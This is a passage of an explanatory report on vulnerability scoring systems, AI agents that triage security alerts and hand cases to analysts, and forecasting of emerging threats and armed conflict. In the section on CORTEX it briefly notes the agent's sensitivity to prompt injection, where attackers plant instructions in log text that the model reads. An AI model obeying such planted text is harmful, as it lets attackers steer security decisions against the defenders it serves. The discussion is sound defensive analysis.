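In August 2025, Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on those 600 flaws, which Microsoft had disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a research model that estimates how likely an attack is from a flaw's description and the product's history. On the day they collected the data, EPSS had scored only 458 of the flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

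The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the bands were of equal width and the systems spread their scores very differently. CVSS put more than half of the flaws in its top three bands, while EPSS put only four flaws in the three highest bands that contained any. Two such systems could rank the flaws in the same order and still have a kappa near 0. When the researchers compared the order of the flaws instead, they found a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

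Hellsten and colleagues published a smaller comparison in September 2026, based on the Ukrainian electricity network that attackers shut down in December 2015. The real network's configuration is not public, so they reconstructed a simplified version and found 592 flaws in its software. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a proprietary score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six authors. The main analysis covers the 113 flaws with full scores under both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS.

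EPSS and IronMiner ranked the flaws in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to recognise flaws in CISA's catalogue, so it and EPSS both estimate how likely a flaw is to be attacked. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC correlated weakly with all the other systems. SSVC's weak correlations are harder to interpret because it labelled 621 of the 659 records in the full dataset Track, which leaves little order to compare.

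Most disagreement between the systems therefore seems to come from differences in what they measure. A flaw can correctly have a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.1% if an attack would be devastating but nobody is likely to attempt one. Koscinski and colleagues argue that all 13 exploited flaws should have had CVSS scores above 9, but CVSS doesn't measure exploitation, so a lower score is not a mistake. Their complaint about EPSS is fairer, since EPSS is meant to predict attacks, yet nine of the 13 had scores below 10% and three others had no score. There is also real inconsistency within CVSS, because NIST and the other submitter disagree about how hard the attack is for CVE-2025-31957, and they can't both be right.

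The two studies suggest different remedies. Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging the scores may only add noise, and recommend interpreting them in light of how important each system is to the organisation. Hellsten and colleagues propose combining them, for example with this formula:

priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

The formula from Hellsten and colleagues gives SSVC a number from 2 for Track to 10 for Act. Raising a flaw's EPSS score from 2% to 60% increases its priority by 57%, while moving it from Track to Act multiplies its priority by five. Under the expected-loss rule, the same rise in likelihood would multiply the expected loss by 30. Hellsten and colleagues call the formula a heuristic that nobody has formally validated, and say the SSVC numbers are subjective. A company that buys a product with a combined score accepts somebody else's judgement of how much likelihood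 should count, often without seeing it.

### Can language models answer the SSVC questions?

Answering four questions about each of 10,000 flaws would take a security team a long time, so it makes sense to try language models. In October 2025, Al Haddad and colleagues reported a test of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on their 384 flaws. They used 12 styles of prompt, told the models which of the three organisations they worked for, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 41,472 queries per model. The models answered the four questions, and ordinary software then worked out the SSVC outcome.

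The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines efficiency and coverage into one figure between 0 and 1. The best results for each question were:

| Question | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

All four results came from Gemini, using the prompt that worked best for each question, so typical performance was worse. Prompts with worked examples generally did better than prompts with only instructions.

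The low mission score is weaker evidence than it seems. CISA's dataset has no answers to the mission question, so the researchers assigned one answer to each organisation. For the electricity company the correct answer was always "high", even if the flaw affected software that didn't matter to the power supply. A model that sensibly gave a lower answer for such a flaw would have lost marks.

Judged against the outcomes derived from the reference answers, all four models also overstated urgency more often than they understated it. The worst did so in about 64% of cases. Exaggeration defeats the purpose of a ranking when staff time is short, even though it may seem the safer error. At that rate, a list of 10,000 flaws would include about 6,400 with overstated urgency, nearly 13 times as many as the staff in the earlier example can fix. Only Gemini gave the right outcome more often than one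 that was too urgent, but it was also the most likely to understate urgency, which could leave a dangerous flaw open.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers left out the most expensive ones available at the time. Their follow-up, *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), tested three of the same models on 192 flaws from before the models' training data ended and 192 from afterwards. The models tended to do better on the later flaws, so they had evidently not just memorised the answers. The researchers suspect that outdated assessments in the training data misled the models about older flaws, but they did not test this explanation directly.

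Newer models have been tested at scale on CVSS, though not on SSVC. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six models score more than 31,000 recent flaws, and GPT-5 had the highest precision. But all six got availability wrong for the same 29% of flaws and attack complexity wrong for the same 18%, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs can assist with vulnerability scoring, but context still matters* (2025). Combining their predictions helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the errors to vague or incomplete descriptions, so a second model reading the same description is a poor check on the first.

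Specialised training can help. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes a model trained to assess vulnerabilities and justify its answers. On 6,446 vulnerability reports from 1,986 software projects, it beat the best competing method by 5.3% to 35.2%, depending on the measure.

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and concludes that language models should gather evidence for analysts and should not score or rank flaws on their own. It distinguishes assessing a flaw in general from judging its consequences for a particular system. Current models would probably beat the 2025 results on the three technical questions. They might also draft a good answer to the mission question if the company gave them an accurate list of its systems and what each one supports. Someone there would still have to decide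 whether, for example, a day without payroll is worse than a leak of customer addresses.

### Who chooses the cut-off and accepts the remaining risk

A risk score becomes a policy once someone sets a cut-off. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) propose treating a flaw as urgent if it has a CVSS score of at least 7.0 and either appears in CISA's catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. In a test on 28,377 flaws, the rule reduced urgent work by about 95% while covering 85.6% of the flaws that attackers were reported to have used. It postponed the other 14.4%. Many security teams would welcome that trade-off, but the data can't show whether it is acceptable to a particular hospital or bank.

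The 8.8% cut-off also depends on an unstated assumption about losses. If every repair costs £40,000, it is right only for flaws that would each cause a loss of about £455,000 (£40,000 ÷ 0.088). Used alone for flaws A and B, it would select B and leave A, the opposite of the choice under the expected-loss rule. Shimizu and Hashimoto used version 3 of EPSS, so the same cut-off may now select a different share of flaws. The CVSS condition would also have postponed the repair of one of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, which had a CVSS score between 5 and 6, even though attackers were already using it.

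Tie-breaking rules matter for the same reason. A list of the top 20 Microsoft flaws by CVSS contained 198, because so many shared the score of the flaw in 20th place. If a screen shows only 20, the software has to choose which ones, perhaps by publication date or order in the database. The importance of the affected system would be a more sensible tie-break, but it works only if somebody has recorded how important each system is.

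In most organisations the security team sets the cut-offs, often by keeping the product's defaults. Senior managers set the budget, which determines how far down the list the staff can get. The manager who depends on a system, such as the head of payroll, normally accepts the risk of leaving its flaws open and refers the largest risks to the executives. In US federal agencies, a senior "authorizing official" formally accepts the risk of operating a system. Accepting a risk is a separate matter from being legally responsible for it.

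Software settings can take these choices away from the people who are supposed to make them. Under CISA's version of SSVC, supervisors hear about flaws rated Attend, and senior leaders hear about those rated Act. Suppose the electricity company's software defaults to "low" on the mission question. The office-software flaw is then rated Track, and the leaders never learn that attackers are using a flaw that could affect the power supply. Other settings with similar effects include the minimum score for creating a repair request, the weights in a combined score and how long staff can dismiss a warning.

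An organisation that deliberately accepts a risk needs to record who accepted it, on what estimates and until when. For flaw B, the record would name the responsible manager and give the expected loss of £30,000 and the £40,000 cost of repair. It would also set a review date within 60 days, because by then fixing the flaw would be the better choice on the same estimates.

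## How AI agents triage security alerts and when they hand a case to a person

A closed alert usually isn't reviewed again, so a wrong decision to close it tends to stand, whereas an unfixed software flaw stays on the list of flaws to fix. Analysts can't read every alert, and some security operations centres now have an AI agent review alerts first. The agent is a language model that can search logs and use the results of one search to choose the next.

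### One alert from arrival to verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple agent of this kind. In their test, a detection system reports only "Suspicious behaviour" on a web server. The investigation then has four steps:

1. A fixed query summarises recent network events, including the number of alerts and the addresses that appear most often.
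2. A language model reads the alert and this overview, then plans a search. It can pick up to four prepared database queries, write one of its own, and search text logs for words such as "failure".
3. A second call to the model condenses the results into a short summary.
4. A third call reads only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain or "requires further investigation". The last of these sends the case back to step 2 for one more round.

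In a working security centre, a benign verdict would close the alert, and a malicious or uncertain one would send it to an analyst. Triage is only the choice between closing an alert and escalating it, though some products also act on the verdict, for example by disconnecting a machine.

The models gave significantly more accurate verdicts with the four steps than without them. The test used one invented alert and two half-hour periods of logs, one with an attack and one without, so we can't tell from it how often the agent would fail in practice. Step 4 is also a weak point, because a fact left out of the summary can't affect the verdict.

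Older triage systems use only the data they are given. A fixed rule might close every login alert from inside the company's network. It gives the same answer every time and anyone can check it, but it would also close alerts about an intruder who was already inside. A classifier, a model trained to sort alerts into categories, weighs many properties of an alert at once and can use patterns that nobody wrote down. But it receives the same set of properties each time and can't retrieve a deciding fact from another log. An agent can search other logs, but it has to judge when it has searched enough. It is also slower, costs more and may give different answers on different runs.

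### Why most flagged alerts are false

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its triage system flags 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| Closed | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Analysts receive about 110 alerts a day, and only 9% are real threats. The system screens 999 harmless events for every real threat, so if it wrongly flags just 1% of them, it produces about ten false alarms for each real threat. It would have to cut that rate to 0.1% for half of the alerts to be real.

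The example may assume too high a share of real attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, the same system would flag about 101 alerts a day, only one of them real.

The system also closes a real alert every ten days on average, or about 36 a year. Nobody learns of these unless the attack is discovered some other way. Spot checks are unlikely to find them, because only about 1 in 99,000 closed alerts is real. If analysts rechecked 100 closed alerts a day without error, they would find a real one about once every 2.7 years.

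An attack often sets off several alerts, so the centre has more than one chance to notice it. But these chances are not independent, because a system that misreads one alert will probably misread similar ones.

### How agents miss attacks in ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which triage agents have to find the evidence themselves, whereas some other tests supply it with the alert. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a system that stores logs and raises alerts. They then sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. For each one, the agent could search the surrounding logs and had to close the alert or escalate it.

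The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine below are calculated from totals in the study.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
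| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |

The simplest method did best and was also the cheapest. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

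Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned some. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of these closures (18%) were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample, so closing the same number of alerts at random would have been about as accurate.

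Self-review also made verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and overturned 132. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had only reinterpreted records it already had. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, whereas Chain-of-Verification mostly dismissed attacks it had already detected.

The agents did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though only escalated alerts get a second review. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

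The 40% miss rate for alerts can't be read as a miss rate for attacks, because all 225 alerts came from one campaign. Of these, 220 recorded two noisy kinds of website scanning, and analysts who received the 134 alerts that the agents did not miss would almost certainly have noticed the campaign. The sample provides little evidence about how the agents would handle an intruder who triggers only one or two alerts, since it contains just two from the stage at which the attacker gained administrator powers.

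### Making it harder to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. A Strategist model chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. An Adversary model checks the proposal against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge model decides or requests more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only if there is a positive reason to consider it harmless or the search is sufficiently complete.

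One harmless alert concerned seven successful logins to an employee's mailbox in three minutes. The Strategist called it an attack, with 95% confidence, because the timing looked automated. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same records. The Judge closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones. Three of the seven misses had log lines identical to lines from harmless activity. On a second recorded attack, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. In the main test, 95% of the alerts it flagged were real, but that share was so high only because attacks were common there. With the same error rates and 10 real alerts among 10,000 a day, about 8% of flagged alerts would be real, and AIDA would close about 114 real ones a year. It cost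 about 11 cents per alert, or $1,090 a day at that volume.

How much of the improvement comes from debate between several models is unclear. In a smaller test, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text, but it raised five false alarms to the full system's one. The Strategist is instructed that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that for scanning, the alert itself may be the only evidence. Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test were for scanning. Good instructions may therefore explain most of the gain in coverage, with the Judge mainly removing false alarms.

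The choice of model also matters a lot. With AIDA's full design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only about 9% of attack alerts. GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, which might miss fewer than 40% of attack alerts even with the simplest method.

### CORTEX and the wider evidence

A year earlier, in *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) had divided triage among several agents. One agent manages the process, and another decides which of seven kinds of investigation an alert needs. Specialist agents then gather evidence and apply set criteria. For a suspicious login, one criterion is whether the user appeared in two places more than 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. A final agent combines the findings and writes a report. If any specialist recommends escalation, the alert goes to an analyst.

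Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working security centres. For alerts that needed action, its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. The paper's definition of that rate is ambiguous, so the figures may not be comparable with the 1% in the example above. The main results don't include the share of real threats that CORTEX missed. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a company in the field.

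The extra work more than tripled the median time per alert, from 45 seconds to 152. A centre with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 18 copies running around the clock.

In ALERT-BENCH, the best of the five basic methods escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts (60%). Escalating an alert whenever any of the five recommended it would have raised that to 199 (88%), but it would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

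Researchers have built many alert triage systems but tested few of them in working centres. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications, including 87 core studies of AI methods, and found field evidence for only a small subset of these. Most of the rest rely on public datasets or simulations. They also found too little testing in unfamiliar networks and against attackers who try to fool the system. The lack of testing against such attackers is a particular worry for language models, because logs contain a lot of text that attackers choose, such as the web addresses they request. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.

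### When to hand over a case

An agent that escalates whatever looks like an attack takes no account of whether an analyst would do better. Learning to defer is a method that does. The system passes a case to a person when:

chance the machine is wrong × cost of the error > chance the person is wrong × cost of the error + cost of the person's time

Suppose a missed attack costs £50,000, ten minutes of an analyst's time costs £10, and analysts miss a quarter of the real attacks they examine. The model is about to close two alerts.

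| Model's estimate that the alert is real | Expected cost if the system closes it | Expected cost if an analyst examines it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1,000 | £250 + £10 = £260 | Defer |
| 0.01% | £5 | £1.25 + £10 = £11.25 | Close |

The break-even point is about 1 in 3,750, so an analyst should see many alerts that are very probably harmless. Analysts' time is worth more when they are busy, because ten minutes spent on one alert may leave another unread.

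Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, replaced these costs with points. In their system, four classifiers vote on an alert's priority, from "normal" to "critical". A separate program then accepts the result or defers the alert to an analyst, and learns from the points it earns:

- If the analyst corrects the priority to critical, it gains 9 points.
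- If the analyst corrects it to normal, it gains 1 point. Corrections to the levels in between earn 3 to 7.
- If the analyst agrees with the classifiers, it loses 5 points.
- If it does not defer the alert, it scores 0.

The program gradually learns to defer the kinds of alert that analysts tend to correct. The points reflect a judgement about how much analysts' time is worth. Counting only the immediate reward, deferring a truly critical alert earns more points on average if the classifiers have more than a 36% chance of being wrong. For a normal alert, the threshold is 83%.

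The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public datasets. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. They compared the program with a fixed rule that defers an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agree.

| Critical alerts given the right priority | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CICIDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
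| Fixed rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Learned deferral | 97.7% | 100% |

The 100% figure covers only the 348 of 553 critical alerts that the program reached before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the priorities the classifiers had given them, so the figure for all 553 is about 86%, still a large improvement on 62%. The program also reduced the number of deferred alerts over time on the first dataset, from 16 an hour to 10, but the number stayed at 13 on the second.

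The simulated analyst was always right because its answers came from the datasets' labels. This sets the chance of human error in the formula to zero, which makes deferral look better than it is. Real analysts get tired, and some rely too heavily on the system's verdict.

### Confident mistakes

Deferral depends on the model's estimate of its own error, which is least reliable for attacks unlike those in its training data. A classifier's confidence reflects how clearly an alert matches a learned pattern. An intruder with a stolen password and ordinary administration tools can trigger alerts that closely match the pattern for routine work. Suppose such an alert has a 30% chance of being real, but the model estimates 0.01%. Using the figures above, the rule compares an expected loss of £5 with £11.25 and closes the alert, although the true expected loss is £15,000.

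The simulation seems to contain mistakes of this kind. On CICIDS2017, the fixed rule left 21 critical alerts marked as normal. The rule defers whenever fewer than three classifiers agree, so at least three apparently agreed on the wrong answer each time. All four were trained on the same data, which made their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among independent classifiers.

The learned program got every critical alert right in the same comparison, which suggests that feedback can correct confident mistakes once an analyst has seen similar cases. But the program receives feedback only on alerts it defers. Closing an alert scores 0 whether it was harmless or critical, so the program can't learn from a new kind of attack that it never defers. To keep learning, it makes some choices at random, but under the study's settings the share of random choices falls from 75% at the start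 to about 7% after 12 weeks.

A centre could permanently hand a small random share of alerts to a person, but real attacks are so rare that this would seldom find one. Staging test attacks is more informative because the team knows the right answer for every alert those attacks trigger.

### When analysts' past decisions go out of date

Analysts' feedback can become misleading even if it was correct when they gave it. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *REFINE* that a sign of attack which analysts used to escalate may need no action once the company blocks it at the edge of its network. A model trained on the old decisions would keep escalating it. The danger is greater when alerts that analysts used to ignore become important. For example, if a company moves its payroll to a former test server, a model may keep closing alerts about that server.

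The proposed system, REFINE, keeps its triage criteria in a written document that a language model follows. A model repeatedly revises the document based on analysts' recent decisions. The system accepts a version only if using it leads to escalating every alert in a set of 100 that analysts had escalated. Among the versions that pass, the system picks the most accurate one. If no version passes, all the alerts go to people.

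The researchers tested REFINE on four kinds of alert from a large company, using 150 later alerts of each kind. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Kind of alert | Accuracy on past alerts | Accuracy on later alerts | Real threats among later alerts | Coverage of those threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 78.0% | 63.0% | 66 | 100% |
| Suspicious programs | 76.3% | 77.7% | 60 | 80.7% |
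| Theft of Windows credentials | 90.7% | 53.7% | 19 | 100% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 99.0% | 98.3% | 5 | 100% |

Perfect coverage of past alerts did not guarantee that later threats would all be caught. For suspicious programs, REFINE missed about 12 of the 60 threats, though the two rival methods that also learned from past decisions missed 25 or more. The 100% in the last row is weak evidence because it is based on five threats, and a system that catches 55% of threats would catch all five about once in 20 attempts.

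Accuracy on credential alerts fell because the company's software had changed. Nearly 88% of the harmless alerts in the later period came from programs that were absent from the earlier one, such as new security tools. REFINE correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. Its mistakes were the safer kind, since it sent harmless alerts to analysts and missed no threats. But it saved analysts far less work than the earlier results had suggested.

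In these results, a "threat" is an alert that the company's analysts chose to escalate. Chen and colleagues say these decisions reflect the company's priorities and risk tolerance, not a universal truth. If analysts wrongly closed the alert for a real attack, REFINE can learn to close similar alerts and still score 100% coverage.

REFINE starts again with recent decisions if spot checks find a missed threat or if accuracy falls sharply. This should keep it closer to current practice, but once the agent closes most alerts, the recent records will be mostly its own decisions unless people keep examining some alerts. A team that reuses analysts' decisions also needs to record the reason for each one. If analysts closed an alert because the firewall blocked the address, that decision should expire when somebody removes the block.

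## How AI detects emerging threats before anyone has listed them

An emerging threat is one that nobody has listed yet, such as an intruder with a new technique, an unnamed form of sabotage, or a war in a country that has been at peace. EPSS scores published flaws and triage agents review alerts from other software, so analysts use three other methods to look for emerging threats. Anomaly detection finds departures from normal behaviour, text analysis finds subjects that are becoming more common, and forecasting estimates the chance of a predefined event.

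### Departures from normal

Anomaly detection starts from a record of ordinary activity. Suppose a company measures how much data each employee's account sends out of its network every day. One account averages 200 megabytes, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 50. The software scores each new day:

anomaly score = (today's amount − average) ÷ standard deviation

If the account sends 2,000 megabytes one night, the score is 36, and software that flags any score above 3 raises an alert. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to describe the attack beforehand. Larger systems apply the same idea to hundreds of measurements at once.

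The score measures how unusual an event is, not how dangerous it is. The employee may be backing up a laptop. If daily totals follow a bell curve, about 0.13% will score above 3 by chance, so a company with 5,000 accounts would get about seven false alarms a day. Real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve would have, so the true number would probably be higher. An intruder who copies an extra 100 megabytes a day scores about 2 and goes unnoticed. An intruder who was already active when the software learned the pattern is even harder to catch, because the software treats the theft as part of normal activity.

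### Trends in text

Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of change, often in news reports, social media and incident records. A language model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups documents with similar numbers and counts the documents in each group every week.

Suppose a government office collects 40,000 reports a week. One group, about drones near electricity substations, has 6 reports in the first week of March, 9 in the second and 45 in the third. The software shows an analyst the trend and a few sample reports. The analyst then has to find out whether 45 people saw drones or 45 websites copied one story.

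An older technique, topic modelling, treats each article as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to appear together. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reduces more than six million newspaper articles to 15 topics and combines these with records of past violence to predict deaths in armed conflict. A fixed set of topics is poorly suited to detecting new threats, because articles about a new subject get divided among the existing topics, which makes its growth hard to see.

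Even a real pattern may not help with prediction. ScienceBlog's *Why Modern Algorithms Still Struggle to Forecast Conflict* reports on a study in which Niraj Kushwaha and his colleagues used machine learning to sort nearly three decades of African conflict records. The same three types kept appearing: major unrest in populous regions, local conflicts within one country, and brief flare-ups in remote areas. But a conflict's type was almost unrelated to its death toll.

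### Forecasts of defined events

A forecasting model learns which conditions came before past events, then estimates the probability or size of a future one. Conflict models may use data on crime, strikes, weather and the economy, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. One of them, CAST, forecasts up to six months ahead and comes from ACLED, a non-profit that tracks political violence. For July 2023 it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, but a single success is little evidence of how often it is right.

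Unlike the other two methods, forecasting requires somebody to first choose which event to predict. A model that forecasts battle deaths can warn of a war in a new place, but not of an attack on the banking system.

### Why there is no answer key

Unlike a team that ranks known flaws, a team that scans for new threats often can't tell afterwards whether a warning was right. If no attack has followed the drone reports, the drones may have been harmless, the extra police patrols may have deterred an attacker, or the attack may come next year. Two analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether drones near a substation are a threat.

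Where the outcomes are known, most of them are zeros. Hegre and colleagues divide Africa and the Middle East into cells about 55 km across at the equator. In 99% of the monthly records for these cells, nobody died in the kind of fighting they study. For whole countries, the figure is 87%. The start of a new war is much rarer than another month of an old one, so a model has few examples of new wars to learn from.

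A new kind of threat has no past examples, so a forecasting model can recognise it only if the conditions beforehand resemble those before some earlier event. Hegre and colleagues report that even sophisticated models tend to miss the outbreak of conflict in places that had been peaceful. Anomaly detection doesn't need a resemblance to past threats, but as a result it flags many harmless oddities.

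### How to score a warning

Three measures are useful where somebody can establish what happened:

- Precision among the top *k* = real threats among the *k* highest-ranked warnings ÷ *k*
- Lead time = date of the event − date of the first warning
- Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

Precision among the top *k* suits an office that has time to investigate only *k* warnings. If the office investigates the top ten and seven turn out to be real, precision is 70%. The measure does not count threats ranked eleventh or lower.

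A warning has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a model that searches for past sequences of violence similar to the present one. It uses six-month forecasts, because three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve is probably beyond the limit of reliable prediction. Accuracy can fall steeply as forecasts look further ahead. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the average precision of the HydraNet model fell from about 0.6 to below 0.25 by the end of the forecast period. (Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure used for EPSS.) A long lead time is also worthless without precision, since an office could give early warning of every war by predicting war everywhere, every month, but most of its warnings would be false alarms.

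The Brier score applies to probabilities. Here are two forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting starts in country A within six months | 80% | It did (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Fighting starts in country B within six months | 30% | It did not (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The Brier score is the average of 0.04 and 0.09, or 0.065. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

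As with EPSS, a low Brier score is easy to achieve when events are rare. Suppose fighting starts in 2 of 100 countries. A forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance scores 0.02. Another gives 30% to four countries, including the two where fighting starts, and 0% to the rest. That forecaster scores about 0.012. Both scores look excellent and are very close, although only the second forecaster gave any warning. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

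### The VIEWS conflict forecasts

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is one of the few warning systems with a long public record. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed it, and The Economist reports that the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted it. Every month it forecasts conflict up to three years ahead, using data on past violence, the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. Its main forecast is the number of deaths in state-based conflict, where at least one side is a government.

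PRIO (2025) says the VIEWS top-ten forecast included six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. PRIO calls this a strong record, but it is difficult to judge without a comparison. Large wars often last for years, so a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries might have done as well.

For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month but was well below the 7,200 deaths recorded there in 2025. PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts tend to be conservative. Iran was not among the ten countries listed, although by May 2026 The Economist was describing an uneasy truce between Iran and the United States. Omitting Iran will prove a mistake only if its death toll for the year is among the ten highest.

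Across the field, forecasting models have compared poorly with simple rules. VIEWS ran a competition to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths, and a forecast of "no change" everywhere beat most of the entries on common measures. When nearly all the records are zeros, "no change" is nearly always right, but it is useless as a warning because it can never predict that a war will start.

For the next challenge, the organisers therefore asked for a range of possible death tolls and their probabilities instead of one number. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths have the same average, 1.2, but a government would want to know about the possibility of 120 deaths. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. Each model had to forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024, and also had to make forecasts for six earlier years. The main measure was the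 continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a range of possible numbers and is lower for better forecasts.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes an entry from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The model first estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given cell in a given month. It then estimates how many would die, using only past cases in which people died. Each forecast consists of 1,000 simulated outcomes. If the first step gives 3%, about 970 of them are zeros and 30 are death tolls from the second step.

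The paper compares this model with several simple rules. In the table, "last toll continues" is a version of the "no change" forecast, and "recent local history" uses the previous year's death tolls in the cell and its neighbours.

| Year | Munich model | No deaths anywhere | Last toll continues | Recent local history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.386 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.107 |
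| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.928 |

The model was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in all four years, but so was a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. The model's error was 10% to 13% lower than that of the zero-death forecast in the first three years and less than 2% lower in 2021. Every score was much worse in 2021, probably because of a few extreme death tolls that none of the methods predicted.

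The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the simulated outcomes were zeros, but a significant number of people died. The model also gave raised probabilities to many quiet cells close to active fighting.

Much of the skill in these forecasts comes from data on where people have already been fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces some older VIEWS results in which a baseline model had an average precision of 0.049. Adding the history of conflict raised this to 0.225, and the full combination of models reached only 0.277. The full system scored 0.948 on another common measure, the chance that a randomly chosen cell with conflict ranks above a randomly chosen peaceful one. Even with that score, if 100 of 10,000 cells had conflict, a cell with conflict would on average rank below about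 500 peaceful ones.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team finds three public models, including CAST and VIEWS, useful only once strife is under way. He considers all models unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can produce forecasts for questions that no specialised model covers, such as whether a particular ceasefire will last until June. To test these forecasts fairly, researchers need questions that were settled after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the data may contain the answer.

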